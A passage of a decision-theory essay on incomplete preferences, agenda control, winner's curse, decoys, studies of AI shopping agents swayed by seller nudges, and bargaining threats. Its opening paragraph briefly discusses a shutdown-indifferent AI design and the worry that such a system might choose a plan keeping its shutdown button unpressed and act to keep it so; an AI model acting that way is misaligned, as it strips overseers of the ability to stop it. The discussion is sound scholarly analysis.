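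Petersen denies that an agent which knows what it will be offered changes its preferences when it settles on a plan. A mule that can't rank hay against water still has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, anyone can predict where it will end up, but at the start either was acceptable. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the agent still fills the gaps in its preferences, only at the first moment instead of later. He has in mind Thornley's proposal for AI systems that lack a preference about whether someone presses their shutdown button. Such a system might pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then work to keep it that way. Petersen replies that what is acceptable at the start shows which options the agent does not rank. That seems right about the agent's preferences, but a trader who has seen which way the mule set off can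 use that information whatever the mule prefers.

### Agenda control

A committee chair can have the same kind of power as a trader, because the chair decides what the members vote on next. Majority preferences can run in a circle even if each member's preferences do not. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when policies differ in several dimensions, a chair can usually exploit such circles to reach any policy, assuming members look only at the vote in front of them. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) added that the chair can reach even policies that are worse for everyone than some alternative.

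*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example of three voters, four policies and a chair who has no vote.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Chair | w | x | y | z |

Policy z is in force. The chair proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. Then she proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. If members compare each proposal only with the policy it would replace, all three pass. The committee ends up with w, although every member prefers z.

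Members who look ahead do better if the chair has to fix her proposals in advance. The best she can then get is x, by proposing x first and y second. Voters 1 and 3 prefer z to x, but they can see that rejecting x would lead to a vote between z and y, which y would win. Voter 1 likes y least, so voter 1 votes for x, as does voter 2.

Ali and colleagues let the chair choose each proposal after she has seen the last vote. Suppose there are three votes and everyone knows it:

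1. At the third vote, the chair proposes the policy she likes best among those that can pass. If z is in force the result is y, if y is in force it is x, and if x is in force it is w.
2. At the second vote, suppose y is in force and she proposes x. Passing it leads to w and rejecting it leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 pass it. If z is in force instead, she proposes y. Passing that leads to x and rejecting it leads to y, so voters 1 and 2 pass it.
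3. At the first vote, she proposes y against z. Passing it leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they pass it.

The chair gets w again, this time with voters who foresee everything. Like Jones, they can't keep what they have by refusing once, because if z were still in force at the last vote, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with y. The chair makes no promises about later proposals, so her power comes entirely from being able to respond to each vote.

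Ali and colleagues prove a general result for a finite list of policies, members who are never indifferent, and a number of rounds at least one less than the number of policies. The chair always gets her favourite, whatever policy is in force at the start, if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Standard models almost always meet this condition when policies vary in three or more dimensions. A chair who can attach payments to her proposals can also meet it, and under simple majority rule she then needs only three rounds.

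The chair's power depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which she is severely weakened if a question can be reopened indefinitely. Feld, Grofman and Miller also find, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, that a chair can lead a committee towards the centre of the range of policies much more easily than away from it.

An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee too. Its members are the different rankings that fit what it does prefer, and it prefers one option to another when all the members agree. How far a trader can lead it depends on what it does when the members disagree:

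- If it accepts any swap that at least one member favours, and forgets the past, a trader can take it from A+ to B and from B to A. All the members prefer A+ to A, just as all three voters prefer z to w.
- If every member has a veto, as John and David have over their pizza, no series of swaps can take it to something that they all find worse. Ali and colleagues' result for a chair who can attach payments also excludes voting rules that give anyone a veto. But this agent stays put in the sweetening pump and misses A+.
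- If it follows Thornley's rule, it may make a swap that some members oppose, but it will not accept something that they all find worse than an option it gave up. A committee with this rule would go from z to y and from y to x, and then refuse w.

### How much coherence is worth

Agents may have little reason to guard against clever series of offers if hardly anyone makes them. Adam Bales argues that immunity to money pumps helps an agent only if someone knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and is able to. To exploit circular preferences over a rare mineral, for instance, someone needs a supply of it. He also points out that perfectly coherent preferences do not protect an agent from an employer with greater economic power, a fraudster with a false story or a government that threatens force. As evidence that competition tolerates incoherence, he mentions company boards, which decide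 by majority vote and still survive in ruthless markets. They may survive partly because the person who sets a board's agenda often wants the company to do well, whereas Ali and colleagues' chair wants something that her voters all dislike.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still pressure towards coherence. She describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An ordinary list of upgrades and discounts was enough to cause this, without the gym studying the program's preferences, so Bales's conditions may be easier to meet than they sound.

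Grace sees three ways in which such losses could make agents more coherent: the agent may reform itself, its makers may improve it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. But an agent may have reason not to reform itself. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor whose preferences are not circular. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. As Bales notes, the original system would object, because it prefers C to A. Makers and rivals could still push agents toward coherence, but Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

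Losing trades give an agent a reason to change, but it is also unclear how the agent will change. Grace imagines a creature that has no view on buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, and she expects it to settle on a value of about twelve. But the creature could also stop its losses by remembering what it paid for a red ball and refusing to sell for less, and that may be all the change it needs. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) argues that an AI system can have preferences about its own actions as well as their results and still be as competitive as one likes.

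### Planning for the worst opponent

If a counterpart wants exactly the opposite of what the agent wants, the agent can plan for the worst. In *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) give a method for this when some outcomes can't be ranked against each other. Two players move through a series of positions, partly by chance, and care about what happens along the way, such as delivering a package without entering a forbidden area. The method compares strategies by the worst results they allow. One strategy dominates another if none of its worst results is worse than any of the other's and at least one is better.

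The method first ranks every result. Results that nothing beats get rank 0. Once those are set aside, results that no other remaining result beats get rank 1, and so on. An algorithm then finds the lowest rank that the player can be certain of reaching or bettering, whatever the opponent does. Its running time grows with the square of the game's size and in proportion to the number of ranks. Keeping track of several utility functions at once would be much harder.

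Kulkarni and colleagues try the method on two drones in a five-by-five grid. The first has ten rounds to deliver three packages, and each of its moves has an 80% chance of going as intended. It prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3, and prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering just one of them. It does not rank package 1 against packages 2 and 3 together. The second drone has the opposite preferences and can disable the first if they meet. From some starting cells, the first drone can guarantee a result of rank 0, but from others it can't be sure of delivering anything, because the second drone can get to the packages first.

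Ranks make the problem manageable by ordering results even where the agent has no preference, but this gives a counterpart another way to steer the agent. Suppose the possible results are a cheap picnic (A+), a more expensive picnic (A) and bowling (B). Nothing beats A+ or B, so both get rank 0, while A gets rank 1. The algorithm therefore puts bowling ahead of the more expensive picnic, even though the agent has no preference between them. Adding two cheaper versions of bowling, one better than the other, moves B to rank 2 and puts the more expensive picnic ahead. Whoever lists the possible results can thus change the plan even if the agent has never refused anything.

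Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that if both players use strategies of this kind, neither can improve their worst result by changing strategy alone, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Their proof relies on a lemma that a result's ranks for the two players always add up to the same number. The lemma fails for the three results above. A+ has rank 0 for the agent and 1 for its opponent, and A has rank 1 for the agent and 0 for its opponent, so the ranks of each add up to 1. B has rank 0 for both players, so its ranks add up to 0. The proof therefore does not cover some of the gaps it is meant for.

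Most traders want a profit and do not care whether the customer loses, so planning for a perfect enemy can be too cautious. It also does not settle the choice between the two traders with the same first offer, because an agent gets B at worst if it accepts and A at worst if it refuses. A and B both have rank 1 when A+ and B+ are also on the list.

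## What an offer reveals, and how added options steer a choice

In the trades so far, the agent knew what each option was, even if it could not rank them all. But sellers often know more than buyers about what they are selling. The owner of a used car knows how it has been running, so a buyer can learn something from the owner's willingness to sell it for $3,000. More generally, when someone with a stake in the choice decides which options to offer, the offer is evidence about those options.

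To use this evidence, the chooser asks how likely the menu-setter would have been to offer this menu in each state. If M stands for being offered the menu, Bayes' rule gives

P(s | M) = P(s) × P(M | s) / P(M)

If the menu-setter would have made the same offer in every state, P(M | s) is the same for every s, and the chooser learns nothing about the state from the offer. The more the offer depends on what the menu-setter knows, the more the chooser can learn from it.

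### Which comparisons survive the news

Statewise dominance holds whatever an offer reveals, because the offer changes only the probabilities of the states. If option A beats option B in every state, A is better whatever the probabilities are. If A only weakly dominates B, the offer may rule out every state in which A is better, but that leaves the two tied and never makes B better.

Stochastic dominance has no such protection, because it depends on the probabilities. Suppose a dealer has rolled a die and seen the result. A customer holds ticket B, which pays $10 on a 4, 5 or 6. The dealer, who pays the prizes himself, offers to swap it for ticket A, which pays $10 on a 1, 2, 3 or 4. Before the offer, A stochastically dominates B because it has four chances in six of winning the same prize and B has three. But the dealer saves $10 if she swaps after a 5 or a 6. Say that he always makes the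 offer on those rolls and makes it a quarter of the time on the others:

| | Chance that A wins | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 4/6 | 3/6 |
| After the offer | 1/3 | 3/4 |

After the offer, B stochastically dominates A, so the customer should keep her ticket. The more selective the dealer is, the more the offer counts against A. But if he also makes the offer on more than two thirds of the other rolls, A is still the better ticket.

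If ticket B had paid only on a 3 or a 4, A would win whenever B does, and the customer could swap without worrying about what the dealer had seen. She might still wonder why he was giving money away. Perhaps he doesn't honour A tickets. Her table would then be missing a column for that possibility, and A would no longer dominate once she added it. The guarantee for statewise dominance holds only if the table includes every state that matters, and a generous offer from someone with opposed interests is a reason to check for a missing state.

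The chooser must also learn the same thing whichever option they pick. Being shown a menu meets this condition because it happens before they pick, but having a bid accepted does not, because high and low bids are accepted in different states.

### Buying a company from its owners

In *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1984), Samuelson and Bazerman describe a firm that wants to buy another. The target is worth v dollars a share to its current owners, who know v. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the target would be worth 1.5v under the buyer's management. The buyer makes a single bid, which the owners accept if it is at least v.

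The obvious reasoning is that the target is worth 50 on average to its owners and 75 to the buyer, so a bid of 60 should leave both sides better off. But the owners will accept 60 only if v is 60 or less. For any bid p up to 100, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the owners accept p, then v lies between 0 and p, so it averages p/2.
2. The target is then worth 1.5 × p/2 = 3p/4 to the buyer on average.
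3. The buyer has paid p, so it expects to lose p/4, a quarter of the bid.

If the owners accept a bid of 60, the buyer loses 15 a share on average. The best bid is zero, so no sale takes place even though the target is always worth more to the buyer than to its owners.

The buyer cannot learn this from statewise dominance. Bidding nothing does not dominate bidding 60, because a bid of 60 makes a profit of 15 if v turns out to be 50. Bidding 59 does not dominate bidding 60 either. If values and bids are whole dollars, bidding 60 earns $30 more than bidding 59 when v is 60, and $1 less at each of the 60 lower values. Every bid from 0 to 100 is undominated, so the buyer has to work out averages based on the cases in which the owners accept.

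In a second version of the problem, the target is always worth 30 more to the buyer than to its owners. Samuelson and Bazerman note that a bid of 30 then stochastically dominates all others. A higher bid has the same chance of reaching any given profit but adds a chance of loss, while a lower bid has less chance of making even a modest profit. Stochastic dominance is reliable here because the chances for each bid already account for which owners would accept it. The dealer's customer would make a mistake only if she compared her tickets by the chances they had before he decided to make an offer.

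People do badly at the original problem. Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that Samuelson and Bazerman gave it to 123 people with no money at stake and to 66 who played for money. In both groups more than 90% made a positive bid, and most bids were between 50 and 75. Practice helped very little. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money and saw the target's value and their own profit or loss after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

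Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested whether buyers overbid because they fail to put themselves in the owners' place. They removed the owners and had subjects make a bid and then turn over one of 100 cards with values from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times that value. The best bid was zero, but average bids still ranged from 29 to 39 across the groups.

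Charness and Levin then simplified the problem so that half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. Any bid between those two values is dominated, because it wins only worthless cards and a lower bid wins the same cards for less. Subjects mostly avoided these bids, with between 83% and 91% of bids at 0 or 99, depending on how detailed the instructions were. Zero is the better choice, since a bid of 99 gains 49.5 half the time and loses 99 the other half, but subjects bid zero in only about 30% to 59% of rounds. When Charness and Levin offered other people the same choice as a list of lotteries with the odds written out, 39 out of 46 took the safe option. Their subjects could therefore spot a dominated bid, and most people disliked the gamble when they saw the odds, but the subjects had trouble working out what a successful bid would imply.

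Economists have a name for this mistake. A *cursed* chooser predicts correctly how often the other side will accept, but treats acceptance as unrelated to the state. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, show that the mistake can lead to bids that are too low as well as too high. They discuss an experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman that varied the range of possible values:

| Possible values to the owner | Best bid | Cursed bid |
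|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 |

Cursed buyers overlook that the owners who accept have the less valuable companies, which is a reason to bid less. They also overlook that raising a bid brings in better companies, which is a reason to bid more. The second reason matters more when the range is narrow. Holt and Sherman's subjects bid even more than cursed buyers are predicted to in the first case and even less in the third, so a general eagerness to buy can't explain their errors.

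Auctions can produce the same error. If several bidders estimate the value of one oil field, the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated it most, and winning against more rivals suggests a larger overestimate. Thaler reports an experiment in which groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts, while groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction instead of making the predicted $4.68. Language models make this error too. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the winning model lost 2.54 on average in sealed-bid auctions with four bidders and 5.55 in those with seven.

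### A host who chooses when to offer

The Monty Hall problem shows how much can depend on the rule behind an offer. A contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and offers to let her switch to the other unopened door. If he always does this, switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever her first pick was wrong.

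Now suppose that the host wants to keep the car, and offers a switch only if she has already picked it. Being offered a switch then proves that she should stay. In this game, a contestant who gets no offer keeps whatever is behind her first door, so her chances of winning depend on her policy and on the host's:

| When the host offers a switch | She always stays | She always switches |
|---|---|---|
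| Every time | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Only if her first pick is right | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only if her first pick is wrong | 1/3 | 1 |

Neither staying nor switching dominates the other. Staying guarantees one chance in three against any host, so a contestant who expects the worst should stay. If the host always makes the offer when her first pick is right, and with probability x when it is wrong, switching is better only if x is greater than 1/2. The usual answer to the puzzle therefore depends on the host's rule for making the offer, which people often leave out when they tell it.

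### Decoys

A menu-setter can also influence a choice by adding an option that nobody is meant to take. A *decoy* is an option that one rival dominates but another does not. In Jane's restaurant, the fish cakes are a decoy. The hamburger dominates them, but the monkfish does not, because the fish cakes are better than the monkfish if the chef is bad. Marketing researchers found in the 1980s that adding a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, which they call the attraction effect.

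If Jane's only response to a dominated dish is to delete it, the decoy can't affect her choice. She crosses out the fish cakes and chooses between the same two dishes as before.

A chooser who scores each option against the rest of the menu is easier to move. Suppose Jane looks at one column of her table at a time and gives each dish a point for every other dish it beats. With only the monkfish and the hamburger on the menu, each gets one point. Now the kitchen adds fish cakes worth 4 from a good chef and 2 from a bad one, or else a lobster worth 9 from a good chef and 0 from a bad one:

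| | No third dish | With fish cakes | With lobster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkfish | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hamburger | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Adding the fish cakes puts the hamburger ahead, because the hamburger beats them in both columns while the monkfish beats them in only one. Adding the lobster puts the monkfish ahead in the same way. The kitchen can therefore decide which dish wins by adding another that Jane will never order.

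Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, work out which rules of this general kind a decoy can affect. In their models, a chooser gives limited attention to each attribute of a product. If the chooser credits products for their full rank on every attribute, as Jane does with her points, a decoy can reverse the order of two other products. If a product gets credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first, a decoy cannot make another product more popular unless it also changes which attributes the chooser considers.

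But an added option can also give a careful chooser a good reason to change her mind. Suppose Jane thinks there is a 40% chance that the chef is good. The monkfish is worth ordering only once that chance reaches four in nine (about 44%), so she plans to have the hamburger. Then she notices lobster on the menu. If 60% of good chefs would list it and only 40% of bad ones, the chance that this chef is good rises to 50%. She should now order the monkfish, even though she would never order the lobster, which the monkfish dominates. A restaurant that knows how she thinks will list the lobster whoever is cooking, and if every restaurant does so, she learns nothing from it. So people or machines that respond to a dominated option are not necessarily making a mistake. Whether they are depends on whether the option carried information and whether the menu-setter would have added it anyway.

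### Tests on AI shopping agents

Several research groups have begun to test how language models choose when they shop for a user. In these experiments, the columns of the decision table are product features, such as price and customer rating, instead of states. A product that is at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one is the better choice for any customer who cares about only those features, however they weigh them. But on most shopping sites, sellers write much of the listing, so dominance on the listed features guarantees a better purchase only if the listing is accurate and complete.

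*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an AI agent sees them. The researchers gave 17 models more than 80,000 choices between two products in a mock online shop. Each of the 50 pairs contained products in the same category with similar prices and ratings. In some trials, the researchers gave one product an added sentence, or nudge, such as a claim that it was a best seller. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

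A better rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by about 30 to 80 percentage points for most models, but by only 5 points for the human participants. A lower price made a significant difference of 15 to 34 points for 13 of the models, compared with 9 points for the humans. Cherep and colleagues interpret these gaps as strong biases in the models. That seems too quick for ratings and prices, because the user had stated no preferences and many customers might approve of a simple rule of nearly always taking the better-rated or the cheaper product. If the better-rated product is also more expensive, neither product dominates and the agent has to favour one of them.

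Cherep and colleagues also ran trials in which the two products had the same rating, so the cheaper one dominated on price and rating. Most models usually chose it. Being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by 93 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick and 76 for GPT-5, which means they took the cheaper product in roughly 97% and 88% of cases. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly reacted to price. It nearly always took the product it saw first, so it must have bought the more expensive one about half the time. Those purchases are dominated on price and rating, although the products differed in other ways that might occasionally justify the higher price.

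When Cherep and colleagues matched prices as well as ratings, neither product dominated, and the models became much easier to sway. The nudges raised a product's chance of being chosen by between 10 and 62 percentage points for 14 of the 17 models. Most models also favoured the product they saw second. Dominance rules out none of these choices, so a seller or platform can easily influence them. Two of the ten nudges, free shipping and a free second item, would be real benefits. If such an offer is genuine, the nudged product dominates and the agent is right to take it. Instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations almost disappeared.

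In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a nudge can cost the customer, which its success rate does not show. They showed models two pairs of headphones, or two coffee machines, with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, and swapped the products' positions so that a preference for the first one would not distort the averages.

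At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones described as a best seller with over 10,000 customers every time. It also nearly always chose headphones with an added neutral sentence. But it kept choosing the best seller at a price premium of up to 12.9%, about $17 on a $130 pair, and the headphones with the neutral sentence only up to 2%. The table gives the premium for four kinds of sentence. Its first column of figures comes from a separate test without any added sentence, and shows the share of trials in which the model picked the more expensive of two identical products when their prices differed by 10%.

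| Model | Picks dearer identical product | Best-seller claim | Expert recommendation | "Only a few left in stock" | Positive wording of the same fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 18% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 9.3% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
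| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column of figures is the clearest count of dominated choices in either study. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B almost never made one, while GPT-4o mini and Nova Micro did so in a third of trials or more. Nova Micro's very large premiums for some sentences in the other columns arise because price hardly affects its choices, so they do not show that those sentences are especially persuasive.

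The last column also records dominated choices. One product's description said that nine out of ten buyers keep it, and the other's said that one in ten returns it. Both state the same fact, so a customer gains nothing by paying more for the first wording. When the products differed only in price, GPT-4o almost always avoided the more expensive one, but it would pay up to 22% more for the positive wording. So an agent that avoids dominated options in a simple test can still choose them when a seller writes the descriptions.

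Paying extra for a best seller or an expert's choice is different, because popularity and expert opinion may be evidence of quality. GPT-4o's responses depended to some extent on whether the claim was relevant. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, but one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. If the claims are true, and Buecheler and colleagues told nobody to doubt them, a higher price for a better-supported product is a trade-off between undominated options. But in a real shop, a seller can add such a claim at no cost whether or not it is true. The chance of seeing it is then almost the same for good and bad products, so by Bayes' rule an agent should give it little weight unless someone checks it.

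The platform can also influence the choice through the order in which it lists the products. Buecheler and colleagues tested this with identical products and no added sentences. They found that first place was worth a price premium of at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro. Here the order alone leads a model to choose a dominated product. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse on all these tests.

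### When platforms and sellers both adapt

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates what would happen if a platform and its sellers both learned to exploit such habits. The simulation uses no language model. A formula stands in for the shopping agent and scores each of six products on quality and price, with bonuses for things like a high position, a badge or a persuasive description. A simple learning program adjusts the platform's ranking, and others adjust the sellers' descriptions and their payments for a better position.

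When all of them learn for 20,000 rounds, the customers' average benefit, measured as quality minus price, falls by 37.1% compared with an honest market. The benefit falls by 27.0% if only the platform learns. If only the sellers learn and the platform ranks by quality, customers gain 9.6%, because in this model the better sellers can afford more persuasive descriptions. Sellers' tactics do serious harm only when the platform ranks products entirely by what sellers pay.

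These figures depend heavily on the assumed bonuses. The top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price together account for only about 0.15. Affonso based the bonuses on published experiments with language models and research on human shoppers, but converting those results into points on a single scale takes a lot of judgement. Position causes the largest loss in the simulation, 29.4% when it is the only bias, largely because its bonus is so large. Decoys alone make almost no difference, even though a product with a decoy gets 0.40 extra points. Neither result shows how large these effects are in real shops.

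The simulation shows a limit of dominance reasoning that does not depend on the exact numbers. Price rises with quality across the six products, from 0.32 for the worst, with a quality of 0.20, to 0.49 for the best, with a quality of 0.90, so no product is both better and cheaper than another. An agent that refused every product dominated on price and quality would refuse nothing, and its customers could still suffer the whole loss.

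## Bargaining: offers and threats that respond to a known policy

Affonso's platform and sellers had to learn by trial and error how customers choose. In bargaining, the other side may know the chooser's policy before making an offer, and the chooser may want them to know it. A policy of turning down good offers can then gain the chooser more than it loses, because it can bring in better offers.

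### Ten coins

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder some of ten coins. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything, and the game ends.

Once an offer is on the table, accepting any positive number of coins is better than refusing. The responder can also compare policies, each of which sets the smallest offer she will accept. Suppose first that the proposer fixes his offer without knowing anything about her:

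| | Offer of 1 | Offer of 5 | Offer of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Refuse fewer than five | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Refuse fewer than nine | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Accepting any positive offer never earns less than the other policies and sometimes earns more, so it weakly dominates them.

If the proposer sees her policy first and cares only about his own coins, he will offer the least that she accepts, provided this leaves something for him. A responder who accepts anything gets one coin, while one who refuses fewer than nine gets nine, because the proposer would rather keep one coin than none. The table no longer helps, because her policy now affects which column she is in, as refusing did for the driver in the parked-car case.

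Some proposers might offer one coin whatever her policy is. If the states are the kinds of proposer she could meet, her choice no longer affects the columns:

| | Proposer who responds to her policy | Proposer who always offers one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive offer | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse fewer than nine | 9 | 0 |

Neither policy dominates the other. If the unresponsive proposers all offer one coin, refusing fewer than nine is better on average when the chance of meeting a responsive proposer is above 1/9. The chance must be higher if some proposers offer everyone half, because a demand for nine fails against them too. Suppose 40% of proposers respond to her policy, 40% always offer five coins and 20% always offer one. Accepting everything then earns 2.6 coins on average, demanding nine earns 3.6, and demanding five earns 4.

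A responder with no idea whom she will meet needs another principle, and the usual ones disagree. To get the best guaranteed result, she should accept every offer, which earns one coin against either proposer in the table. To limit how much she could miss out on, she should refuse any offer below nine coins, because she would then miss out on at most one coin, whereas she could miss out on eight by accepting everything.

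### Commitment and credibility

The responder gets nine coins only if the proposer believes that she would turn down eight. But if he did offer eight, turning them down would cost her eight coins and gain her nothing, so he might offer eight anyway, expecting her to accept.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the proposer has to offer at least one coin, the ten-coin game has an equilibrium for each number from one to ten, in which she demands that many coins and he offers exactly that many. *Subgame perfection* also requires each player's strategy to be the best one from every point the game could reach, including after offers he never makes. A plan to refuse eight coins fails this test. In the only equilibrium that passes, he offers one coin and she would accept any offer.

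A commitment can make the responder's refusal credible. Suppose she signs a contract to pay a third party ten coins if she ever accepts fewer than nine. Accepting eight would then lose her two coins, so refusing is the better option on her menu. The contract helps her only if she can't cancel it and the proposer sees it before he makes his offer. The economist Thomas Schelling made such commitments famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down.

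The order of moves matters. If the proposer publicly commits to offering one coin before the responder acts, the responder's best reply is to take it. A player who publicly commits first is called a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets with such a leader in the 1930s.

Some people may not need a contract to bind themselves. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that a sense of fairness and an urge to retaliate seem to commit many people to resisting deals that clearly leave them worse off.

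### How refusals survive without a contract

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that in experiments, most proposers offer 40–50% of the sum and about half of responders reject offers below 30%. If refusing money is weakly dominated, one might expect people to stop with practice.

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) shows that this need not happen. In its model, large populations of proposers and responders divide a pie of 40 units, and strategies that earn more than average become more common. When every strategy starts out equally common, proposers end up offering 9 units. By then, hardly any responders refuse the offers they receive, but enough would refuse less than 9 to make lower offers unprofitable.

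A smaller version of the game shows why. The proposer can make a high offer, which gives both players 2 and which the responder always accepts, or a low offer, which gives him 3 and her 1. If she refuses the low offer, both get nothing. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept low ones. These shares change at the following rates:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

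rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

A high offer earns the proposer 2, and a low offer earns him 3y on average, where y is the share of responders who accept low offers. High offers therefore spread as long as y is below 2/3. Willingness to accept low offers always spreads, but at a rate proportional to 1 − x, the share of proposers who make low offers. Refusing low offers is weakly dominated, but it lowers a responder's payoff only when she receives one, so she loses less on average as low offers become rare.

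Mistakes can upset this balance. If a few proposers keep making low offers by mistake, responders who refuse them keep losing money, and refusals may die out. But responders make mistakes too. In the model, their mistakes pull y towards 1/2, where high offers are still more profitable. When mistakes are rare, high offers can survive in the small game only if responders make mistakes more than about 5.8 times as often as proposers. In the full game, proposers' final offers out of 40 were as follows:

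| Proposers' error rate | Responders' error rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Gale and colleagues expect responders to make more mistakes, because someone who receives low offers has little to lose by misreading the game. When they made error rates depend on how much was at stake, the final offer was 9 in all 16 versions they tried. They warn against attaching much importance to that number, since it depends on which mistakes people make. Changing the payoffs can also change the outcome. If a low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3 in the small game, low offers would earn more on average than high ones even if half of responders refused them, and the high offers would disappear.

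Nowak and colleagues obtain larger offers by adding reputation. Their players take both roles, and each has a usual offer and a minimum they will accept. When players know nothing about each other, both fall close to zero. Nowak and colleagues conclude that any evolutionary process would produce this result, which seems too general given what Gale and colleagues found. In the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, new players copy a successful player's minimum with a change of at most 0.5% of the pie, so, unlike in the model by Gale and colleagues, mistakes don't keep bringing back responders with high minimums.

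The model then lets some players find out which offers a responder has accepted before. A proposer makes his usual offer or the smallest offer he knows the responder has accepted, whichever is lower. The simulations have 100 players, who play an average of 50 rounds in each role per generation. As more players hear about each deal, offers and the minimums responders will accept both rise towards half the pie. A responder who refuses a low offer gives up that offer but protects her reputation, which brings her better offers from other people later, even if she never meets the same proposer again.

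Fair players also don't need to start as the majority. Suppose they offer and demand 40% of the pie, while everyone else offers and accepts a much smaller share. If fair players offer an average of 10 percentage points less to people who might accept less, the fair players take over once they exceed 30% of the population.

This model leads to an even split partly because Nowak and colleagues don't let players demand more as responders than they keep for themselves as proposers. This rule excludes policies like offering five coins out of ten and demanding nine. Reputation gives responders bargaining power, and Nowak and colleagues note that without the rule, proposers who knew each responder's minimum exactly would end up handing over almost everything.

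### Threats

The responder who demands nine coins is making a threat, because she will destroy all ten if she doesn't get them. Gale and colleagues point out that their small game has the same structure as the chain-store game, in which a shop threatens a price war against any rival that opens nearby. Once a rival has opened, a price war hurts the shop too. So policies of carrying out threats and of resisting them can have the same form. Each involves accepting a loss on some menus to influence which menus appear, and dominance does not rank the victim's policy above the extortionist's.

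Suppose a gang steals a company's files and demands $10,000 not to publish them. Publication would cost the company $50,000. If the gang is certain to carry out its threat, and the demand won't be repeated, refusing is $40,000 worse than paying whatever else is true, so it is strictly dominated. But a policy of refusing may lead to fewer threats. Let N be the number of threats that a company known to pay receives in ten years, let R be the number that a company known to refuse receives, and let c be the chance that the gang carries out a threat after a refusal. The policies then cost

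paying: N × $10,000

refusing: R × c × $50,000

If the gang always carries out its threats, a policy of refusing is cheaper only if it prevents more than 80% of them. If half the threats are bluffs, it has to prevent more than 60%. Once a threat has arrived, paying then no longer dominates refusing, because refusing is better against a bluff, but paying is still $15,000 cheaper on average.

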